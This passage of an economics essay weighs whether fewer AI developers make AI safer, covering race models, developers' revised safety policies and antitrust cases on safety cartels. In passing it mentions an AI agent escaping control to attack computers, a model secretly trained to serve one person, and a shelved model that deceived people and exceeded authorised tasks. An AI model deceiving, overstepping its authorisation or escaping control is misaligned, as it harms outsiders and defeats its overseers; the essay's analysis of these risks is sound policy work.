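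Insured depositors get their money back if their bank fails, so few check how risky its loans are. Michael Keeley (1990) argued that American banks became riskier as deregulation exposed them to competition and left them with less to lose if they failed. Among large banking companies, those with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

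John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) made the opposite argument, that banks with little competition charge higher interest on loans, which leads borrowers to take bigger risks and go bankrupt more often. Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss (2009) found some support for both sides in data on 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries. Banks with more market power had riskier loans but were less risky overall, partly because they held more capital. This is only a correlation, and a bank may have market power because it is well run. The study also doesn't account for how much more the failure of a giant bank can hurt the rest of the economy than the failure of a small one.

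### Who sees the harm and who bears it

| Case | Can the buyer see the harm? | Does the buyer bear it? | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital waiting times, England, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Waits got shorter |
| Heart attack deaths, England, 1990s | Hardly | Yes | More deaths |
| Heart attack deaths, England, after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| Car emissions tests, New York | Yes | Very little | More false passes |
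| Insured bank deposits | Hardly | Very little | Probably more risk |
| Nuclear power, United States | Hardly | Very little | No worse, perhaps safer |

Competition helped most where buyers could see the harm and suffered from it themselves, and did badly where the harm was hidden or fell on someone else. Nuclear power is the exception, probably because a fault that stopped a reactor cost its owner a lot of money, whether or not electricity buyers knew about it. That reason doesn't apply to accidents that leave the company's business uninterrupted.

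Many everyday failures of AI models are like the waiting times, in that customers can see them. If Alder's coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to Birch, so competition should push developers to prevent this. Insecure code is more like the heart attack deaths of the 1990s. The customer will suffer if hackers break in, but can't easily tell which model writes safer code, and may choose the faster or cheaper one. Publishing reliable security tests would help, and would probably do more good in a competitive market than in a monopoly, because customers could act on the results.

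Deliberate misuse is closer to the emissions tests, because attackers want weak safeguards much as drivers want a pass. Few customers are criminals, but honest customers also dislike safeguards that block harmless requests. If Alder's model refuses a security researcher's question, the researcher may try Birch's, and if enough researchers leave, Alder has a reason to loosen the safeguard for everyone. A monopoly would remove that pressure but would not give Alder a reason to pay for safeguards that protect only outsiders.

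An AI agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks other companies' computers resembles the risky bank. Most customers can't see the danger and wouldn't bear most of the damage, so the developer's caution depends on the law and on how much it has to lose. A profitable company has more to lose than a struggling one, but its owners can't lose more than the company is worth. If a company is worth $500 billion and an accident would do $5 trillion of damage, the owners can lose at most a tenth of the damage.

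Buchanan's original argument applies poorly to AI, because a monopolist that raised its prices might not reduce the most serious harms. Higher prices might lead an accounting firm to cancel its subscription, but an attacker who expects a large ransom from a hospital will still pay. A developer can also keep a free version to collect data or sell advertising, so a monopoly would not necessarily reduce the number of users.

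The problem with the emissions tests could also arise when governments check AI models. If developers could choose and pay the licensed testers in Amodei's November plan, a tester that failed too many models would lose business to a more lenient one, as strict garages did in New York. The government could avoid this by assigning testers itself and paying them from a fee that every developer owes regardless of the result.

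## Do fewer AI developers make AI safer?

AI developers often act as if whoever builds the most powerful system first will keep most of the reward. Economists model such races separately from ordinary competition, in which a business that loses one customer can still win the next. In most of their models, competitors take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. But how far ahead the leader is can matter as much as the number of rivals, and a developer with no rivals would have a great deal of power.

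### The race to the precipice

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. It models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

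After that, only the winner's caution matters. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. That can make up for any gap in capability if capabilities range from 0 to 1, but only for gaps of up to 1 if they range from 0 to 10.

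Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. With n teams, the level of safety at which no team gains by changing its choice alone is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one of them cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one point more likely to end in disaster, which costs it the same 0.005.

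With five teams at the same safety level of 0.5, the cut would still gain a team 0.005. It would lose the team only 0.002, because the added risk matters only if that team wins, and it wins just one race in five. So all five keep cutting until their safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at e = 1:

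| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 10 | Five teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because teams cut corners on safety when they know they are weak and want to catch up, or when they see a rival close behind. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams are reckless, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

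Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster in every case. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5 in the μ = 1 race where teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and encouraging groups to merge.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out everything the teams care about. That assumption fits an AI that escapes all control, but not an attack on a hospital, which might do the developer almost no harm.

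### A big lead can buy caution

When every team's capability is public, the winner's level of safety depends only on enmity, e, and its lead over the runner-up. When e = 1, safety equals the lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. This is because the leader can give up its whole lead to take precautions and still match a rival that takes none. Adding teams makes disaster more likely in this case because it tends to narrow the lead. With μ = 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

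Ten AI developers with one far ahead in capability could be safer than two that are closely matched. But if the ten had similar sales, a concentration index would score the two-developer market as more concentrated, so treating concentration as a sign of safety would make that market look safer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and the danger starts when the better of the two companies' AI models gets ahead of that knowledge. In one possible outcome, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. When the danger is low, the companies only race. At intermediate levels, they may race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger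 is high enough, only restraint is stable.

This result is more encouraging than the older model's, because two selfish companies can slow down without a contract. But they do so to protect their own profits, which a disaster would end. The result also weakens if companies can hide their newest models for longer, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

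Although knowing how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, learning quickly that the rival has stopped can make the race safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can stop developing but can't restart. If each company sees at once when the other stops, they push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a company that always believes its rival is about to stop. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But when companies have some doubts about whether their rival is rational, slightly faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

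The monopolist in this model isn't especially cautious either. It stops when the added risk of ruin from further development exceeds the percentage gain in profit. If another month's work would raise profits by 3% and add a 2% risk of ending them, it continues, however much the ruin would harm everyone else.

A little experimental evidence suggests that leaders are more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step. An unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead, and players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

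The researchers noticed these patterns after their planned tests failed. They had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of their full analysis. Every player had one rival and risked only their own winnings, so the experiment didn't test whether five rivals are worse than two, or how people treat risks to outsiders.

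### Two labs, three labs, five labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the effect of adding developers. The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Its baseline comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

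| Developers | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

The common limit is the speed that would maximise the labs' joint payoff. A single lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace under Gan's formula. Racing labs go faster because each has more to lose from a delay. One of three racing labs would delay another month only if that lowered the cumulative hazard (roughly the risk, while the risk is small) by at least 8.3 percentage points, while labs deciding together would do so for a reduction of 0.25 points. Almost all of this gap exists because a lab that waits alone may lose the prize to a rival, whereas if all the labs wait, somebody still wins it.

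If one of the three labs slowed to the common pace on its own, the other two would slow only part of the way, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is close to the 53% risk in a race between two labs. Going from three labs to two would therefore reduce the risk about as much as one lab slowing voluntarily, and far less than a rule that binds every lab.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Even if the accord led every lab to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the three racing labs would speed up in response, and the risk would still be 54%.

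The 75% is a judgement, and Gan also tries 25%, the figure one forecasting group gave for an AI takeover by 2100. At 25%, the common limit lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Another weakness, which matters more for merger policy, is that Gan assumes each lab keeps its own computers when the number of labs changes. Two labs that merged would pool theirs and might go faster than either did before.

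Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, avoid that problem by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms. They study the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Splitting the pool among more firms still shifts money from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Dziuda explained in her university's account of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

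The same cutoff in the number of competitors determines whether extra resources for firms make AGI safer. They can when there are few competitors, because firms spend part of the resources on precautions, but they can make AGI less safe when there are many. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of what the antimonopoly writers want.

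More competition can delay AI releases as well as speed them up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it first. If releasing first brings a large advantage, both release too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But if tests are unreliable and the technologies are nearly identical, each firm may wait for the other to try its system on the public, and they may release later than is best for them jointly.

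According to the same paper, when customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, a monopolist releases at the right time only if it bears a third of any harm. If it bears less, it releases too early even without competitors, so a monopoly does not remove the need for a good liability law.

### Should there be only one project?

If two labs are safer than three, one might be safest. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call the paper a rough research note, but they take both sides seriously.

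The main argument for a single project is that it would have no Western competitor to race. It could stop at the most dangerous moment, for example just before AI becomes much more capable than people, without losing customers to a rival. Pooling developers' computers might also increase the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later. Thieves would also have fewer security systems to attack.

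A related worry is that, with many projects, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, with several of the programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that one project would bring all these benefits. Teams inside it could still race each other. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the American model. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause it. The security advantage is uncertain too, because one huge project would have many employees and buildings to protect and would be the obvious target.

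Their main objection is that a single project could concentrate power in a few hands. Rival developers have the expertise to notice problems with a competitor's model and a reason to point them out, but a single project would have no rivals. It could keep its best systems for itself, since no competitor would be selling similar ones, and it would probably work very closely with the government. Someone inside might even train the model to secretly serve one person, which outsiders would struggle to detect. At worst, a small group could use the model to seize power and keep it. Korinek and Vipra similarly warn that whoever controls AGI could gain power far beyond the economy.

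A single project also has only one chance to catch its mistakes. Suppose a lab's tests have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a second lab tests the same model independently, the chance that both miss the flaw is 1%. But if three labs each build a model with such a flaw and test only their own, there is a 27% chance that at least one dangerous model is released. So extra developers make AI safer if they test each other's models, but less safe if they only add more models. Rival models share many blind spots, so a second lab's tests probably help less than in this example.

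Governments could build safeguards into a single project. For example, they could let many companies adapt its model and compete to sell access, and ban the project from political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring such limits once it was powerful enough. A company that overcharges loses business to rivals, but a monopoly project would have none, so it would obey the rules only as long as someone could enforce them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) considers a project run by several countries. This would stop any one government from controlling the project, though the countries would have to agree on who decides.

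Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but they stress how unsure they are. They lean this way partly because they believe governments could regulate a race between several Western developers fairly easily. The United States still has no law that does this. If Congress never passes one, the case for fewer developers gets stronger, but the danger from concentrated power doesn't get smaller.

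OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does. This would leave one competitor instead of two when speed is most dangerous. But OpenAI would decide whether its rival was safety-conscious enough, and it would be a poor judge of that because it would have so much to lose by giving up.

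### How long would the followers take?

A merger of American developers can't slow down anyone outside the merger. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were behind the best closed models on sale as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

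Gan's common speed limit would add 51 months to the takeoff period. If a single American developer tried to go that slowly while Chinese developers continued at their current pace, it would lose its lead within the first few months. A developer that had not slowed down would then have the most capable model, and criminals might be able to download it.

However, the followers' current pace depends partly on the leaders. Followers learn from published research and, through distillation, from the leading models' answers. Lawfare argues that because knowledge spreads to competitors, a leader that speeds up often helps them catch up. By the same logic, a leader that slows down gives them less to copy, so a three-month lead might last longer than three months. Nobody knows how much longer, because the leaders have never all slowed down at once. Scores for public models also leave out whatever the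 leading labs have built but not released.

A shortage of chips also holds Chinese developers back. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in other countries. If that is accurate, chip controls could provide more time than a merger between American labs. But Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which chip controls don't stop.

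New American competitors could also enter the market. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI, founded in 2023, had one of the three best models within 17 months. A government that wanted only two or three developers would have to keep newcomers out as well as allow mergers.

### What developers have done under pressure

The conduct of real companies is a useful check on the theoretical models, though none of these companies has ever operated without rivals. In the 20 months after OpenAI released GPT-4, it issued seven updates. Korinek and Vipra point out that several came soon after another company's model took first place on a popular leaderboard. Competition evidently affected when OpenAI released its models, but that doesn't prove OpenAI tested them less, because it may have had finished updates waiting.

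In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

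Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's carelessness to affect its own standards, but not that OpenAI has ever lowered them for that reason.

One careless rival is enough to trigger the clause, so having more rivals makes that more likely. If each rival has a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 41% with five. This is the clearest link between market structure and safety in any of the companies' documents, but the promised conditions could stop it from having much effect.

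Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to pause training if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped this commitment from the new version it published on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that one of its executives saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

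The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept when it revised the policy again in July. So both companies now have safety policies that refer to what their rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

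The timing fits the race models rather well. OpenAI had a clear technical lead when Anthropic made the promise, and several developers were close together by the time Anthropic withdrew it. But this is only one company, and it cited missing regulation as well as competition. A pause would also cost a monopolist money, so a monopolist might have dropped the promise too. Companies also find it more comfortable to blame their rivals than to admit that they wanted the revenue.

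Competition doesn't always push a developer to release a model that does poorly in safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

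This is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes accept a delay in the middle of a race, but weaker evidence that competition protects outsiders. An agent that lies and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. American regulators were investigating the company at the time, and the European Commission had just gained the power to fine it. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

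Anthropic also shows restraint without an agreement by waiting 14 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve that model's successor. The wait is much shorter than the three-month lead over Kimi, so Anthropic can wait without losing the lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but found little evidence on whether such measures work in the long term.

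### Do customers pay for safety?

Hadshar and Davidson point out that competition can also produce a race to the top, in which developers try to look more responsible than their rivals. This only works if customers want safer systems and can recognise them.

Published ratings help customers recognize safer developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI got Ds. In the same month, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* also ranked Anthropic first by share of business customers' language model use, with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

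The order is the same, but that doesn't show businesses chose models for their safety. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, found that companies changed models mainly to get better performance, and Anthropic's models were especially popular for writing code. Among the general public, ChatGPT was far more popular than its better-graded rival.

A change in one company's safety policy is a slightly better test, because the product stays the same. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, customers who cared about it had a reason to leave. Yet by September Dave Karpf, a critic of the company, thought Anthropic was winning the race. Some customers may have left unnoticed, but evidently too few to hold the company back.

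Businesses have reasons to care about some kinds of safety. A bank may pay extra for a model that is less likely to leak its clients' data, but probably not for safeguards that protect hospitals. A national health service pays for both the software and the hospitals, so it has a reason to want those safeguards. If a buyer of that size refused to deal with developers that skipped their cyberattack tests, developers would gain a financial reason to protect people who aren't their customers.

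## Past agreements among competitors on pollution and safety

In the 1950s, car buyers gained little from paying for clean exhaust because other people breathed most of the fumes. Carmakers responded by cooperating, and American antitrust officials eventually sued them for it. European officials have since punished some similar agreements and approved others.

### The smog case

On 1 July 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share their patents and technical data on pollution controls. The federal government encouraged them to work together, according to TIME's *Autos*. But under the agreement, no company could announce a new device or offer it to the public unless the rest consented, as the US District Court for the Central District of California explains in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

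Fifteen states alleged more specifically, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), that the carmakers installed devices only on dates they had all agreed on. One device returned fumes from the crankcase to the engine, which burned them. The carmakers could have fitted it nationwide for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they allegedly agreed to wait until 1963 everywhere except California. A one-year delay would have left millions of new cars without the device.

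*In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, lists three alleged motives. The pollution-control devices were "externalities" that would raise the price of a car without making buyers want it more. The first company to perfect one might win exclusive contracts with governments. And once a device worked, legislators might make it compulsory. The last two motives explain why the carmakers would have wanted an agreement, since one company that developed a working device could have cost the others money.

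In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under section 1 of the Sherman Act, accusing them of eliminating competition in pollution-control equipment. Rivals who agree not to compete in developing a product restrain trade whatever the product does, so the department did not need a new theory about public health.

The carmakers settled that autumn without paying a fine or admitting anything. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The settlement prohibited the conspiracy. A revised version, the same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay devices or to withhold individual statements from regulators.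 They had to license their older patents for free but could still do joint research. The order expired five years later.

People harmed by the smog won nothing under the antitrust laws. Farmers sued over damaged crops, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not claim damages because they did no business in the market for pollution devices. States and cities asked for an order making the companies fit devices to old cars. The trial judge refused, saying that they were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". The appeals court agreed in 1976 because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense", as quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

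Nobody established how much dirtier the agreement made the air. The government's case never went to trial, and the states and cities conceded that they would not try to prove any specific delay. The trial judge observed that the carmakers had competed normally to sell cars, and that the cars caused the smog. So the case is good evidence that antitrust law can end an agreement to hold back safety equipment, but it is weak evidence of how much such an agreement harms the public.

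### The diesel cartel

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Many diesel cars remove these gases by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car that injects more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, met regularly to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, the fluid used in the cleaning, and on how far a car should go between refills, and exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue a car would use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to win customers by cleaning much better than the law required. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021) reproduces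 the Commission's announcement, which said the companies already had the technology to do better.

The Commission relied on Article 101, which expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. It classed the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning that it was so likely to harm competition that officials did not need to prove its effects. It fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All the fines included a 20% reduction because the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

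The Commission only indirectly protected people who breathe the exhaust, because its theory was that the companies had limited their customers' choice of tank size, refill range and cleaning performance. The decision came almost seven years after the conduct ended, and the fines did not compensate anyone with damaged lungs.

Competitors can also break the law by agreeing to keep quiet about safety or environmental performance. In April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies almost £78 million over the recycling of old cars. The law required at least 85% of a car to be recyclable. According to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*, the companies had agreed not to advertise any higher figure, to "avoid a competitive race". They also agreed not to pay the firms that recycled their customers' cars. On the same day, the European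 Commission fined carmakers and a trade association about €458 million for similar conduct, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission and CMA issue fines in end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel settlements* (2025).

### If AI developers made the same agreement

Suppose Alder and Birch could each spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that stops their coding models from helping people attack hospitals. Each company currently earns $15 million a year from national health services. If only one company had the safeguard, the health services would give that company all their business.

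If only Alder adds the safeguard, it spends $10 million and gains $15 million in business, leaving it $5 million better off, while Birch loses $15 million. Birch would do better to add the safeguard too and lose only $10 million. Competition therefore leads both companies to add it, although each would make $10 million more if neither did. An agreement to omit it would save each company that $10 million and leave the hospitals unprotected.

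This is the opposite of the earlier example, in which Alder and Birch skipped their tests because they would lose customers if they delayed. An agreement between competitors can protect outsiders when customers favor the company that moves fastest, but it hurts outsiders when enough customers prefer a careful one.

Competition authorities could challenge the agreement under existing law. In the United States, the Justice Department could use section 1 of the Sherman Act, as it did against the carmakers. In Europe, the Commission could treat the agreement as a limit on technical development. Both could act before an attack on a hospital occurred. The proposed Schiff–Banks exemption would not help the companies, because it protects only conduct meant to reduce a risk.

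The same laws would apply if Alder and Birch agreed to run only the cyberattack tests the AI Act requires, or to hide results that were better than the legal minimum. The recycling cases are a close precedent for an agreement to hide results. American courts would probably reject the argument that competition on safety is wasteful, as they rejected the engineers' argument against competitive bidding.

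But the authorities would have to find the agreement. The diesel case depended on Daimler's confession, and two developers who agreed in a private conversation might leave little evidence. If each decided independently to omit the safeguard, they would not be breaking antitrust law. The hospitals would also have trouble claiming damages, for the same reason as the farmers. A security firm might have a stronger claim if the developers had agreed not to buy its testing tools. In the smog case, an inventor and a maker of pollution-control devices said they could not sell them, and the carmakers accepted that both were within the affected market.

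The diesel case is also useful to developers who want to cooperate honestly. In a letter published as *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's competition department listed several joint activities that it saw no reason to act against. The carmakers could develop shared software for injecting AdBlue, because each company set it up separately for its own cars. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, because each stayed free to demand more. They could also standardise the opening for refilling the AdBlue tank and agree on a common position to present to legislators.

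AI developers could similarly build a shared set of cyberattack tests, agree on a minimum score and report incidents in a common format. An agreement that nobody would aim for a higher score would be much harder to defend. The letter is not a formal Commission decision, but its distinction between a minimum and a maximum is sensible.

### Washing machines, power stations and chickens

The European Commission's best-known approval of an agreement to reduce pollution involved washing machines. In October 1997 the appliance makers' association, CECED, told the Commission that its members had agreed to stop making or importing the least efficient models, classes D to G on the EU's energy label. Nearly every manufacturer and importer in Europe took part. The agreement restricted competition because it took the cheapest machines off the market.

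The European Commission approved the agreement in January 2000, although the official text, *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), is dated a year earlier. Buyers would pay more for a machine but recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how they used it. Power stations would also emit less pollution, a benefit to society that the Commission estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that the environmental benefit would have been enough even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

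This was a favourable case because engineers can measure how much electricity a washing machine uses, the manufacturers still competed on price, reliability and efficiency above the minimum, and outsiders could check whether they kept their promise. EESC (2004), a record kept by an EU advisory committee, lists yearly reports to the Commission and names the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers as the "notary" entrusted with the scheme. The Commission later cleared similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters, according to European Sources Online.

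Two Dutch proposals did less well. In 2013, energy companies planned to close five coal power stations early as part of a national energy agreement. The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, calculated that higher electricity prices would cost customers about €75 million a year, while cleaner air would be worth only about €30 million. It gave no value to the reduction in the plants' carbon dioxide emissions, because the EU caps total emissions and the companies could sell their unused permits to other polluters.

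An agreement on AI safeguards could fail for a similar reason. If Alder and Birch both blocked requests for help with cyberattacks, but attackers could get the same help from a free model, the safeguard might prevent few attacks. Customers whose harmless requests it blocked would still be worse off.

The other proposal was the "Chicken of Tomorrow". By 2020, Dutch farmers, meat processors and supermarkets wanted to replace ordinary supermarket chicken with meat from slower-growing birds that had somewhat more space. In 2015 the ACM reported that the changes would add €1.46 to the price of a kilo of fillet. A survey found that consumers would pay only 82 cents more for better treatment of the birds and the environment, so the authority concluded that the agreement would make consumers worse off.

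The ACM counted the chickens' suffering only to the extent that shoppers would pay to reduce it. An official who used the same method to assess an AI safeguard would ask Alder's customers how much they would pay to protect hospitals. That amount could be far lower than the damage the hospitals would avoid.

However, both improvements happened without the rejected agreements. The Dutch government set efficiency rules that forced the old coal power stations to close in 2016 and 2017. By 2020 the ACM found that chicken in Dutch supermarkets met higher welfare standards than the proposed agreement would have required, after animal welfare groups campaigned and individual supermarkets acted. Both cases support the claim that competitors often don't need an agreement to do better. They are weaker evidence about AI, because shoppers can boycott a supermarket over its chicken more easily than they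 can tell which coding model is most useful to criminals.

### Whose benefits count?

European law allows a restrictive agreement only if it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3). The companies must show a real benefit, such as electricity saved by better washing machines, and consumers must receive enough of it to make up for what they lose, such as through higher prices. The companies may not use the agreement if they could get the same benefit separately or through a less restrictive one. They must also keep competing on something important, such as price or quality.

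The hardest requirement for agreements that protect outsiders to meet is that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The washing machine decision suggested that a large enough benefit to society could satisfy it. The Commission took a narrower position in the sustainability chapter of its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors.

The guidelines require that the consumers who bear the cost are no worse off overall. They may benefit from using the product, as when a machine lowers their electricity bill. They may also value the product's effect on other people and be willing to pay for it, though the companies need good evidence of that. Benefits to society also count if the consumers in the market are among those who benefit and their own share is big enough to compensate them.

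Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe the cleaner air. But if Europeans pay more for cotton clothes and the result is less water pollution near distant farms, the buyers get almost none of the benefit. Under the guidelines, that improvement would hardly count unless the buyers were willing to pay for it.

The CMA's Green Agreements Guidance, also from 2023, is more permissive about climate agreements. Companies defending such an agreement can count its climate benefits to everyone in the UK, including people who never buy the product. For other environmental agreements, the CMA looks mainly at the benefits to the product's buyers. The CMA justifies this exception by the unusual scale of the climate threat. Someone who considers advanced AI a comparable threat could argue for the same treatment, but the guidance does not provide for it.

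The CMA also advises companies informally on environmental agreements and does not expect to fine those that consulted it and dealt with any concerns it raised. A similar service for AI would help developers that wanted to cooperate but feared a fine. It would be slower than an exemption in an emergency, but officials could question the developers before an agreement harmed customers.

### Would an AI safety agreement pass?

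Suppose developers that supply most of Europe agree to add the same safeguard to their models. The safeguard raises customers' costs by €100 million a year and prevents €400 million of damage to people and organisations in Europe. The agreement has a good chance of being allowed under the reasoning in the washing machine decision, because the benefit is four times the cost.

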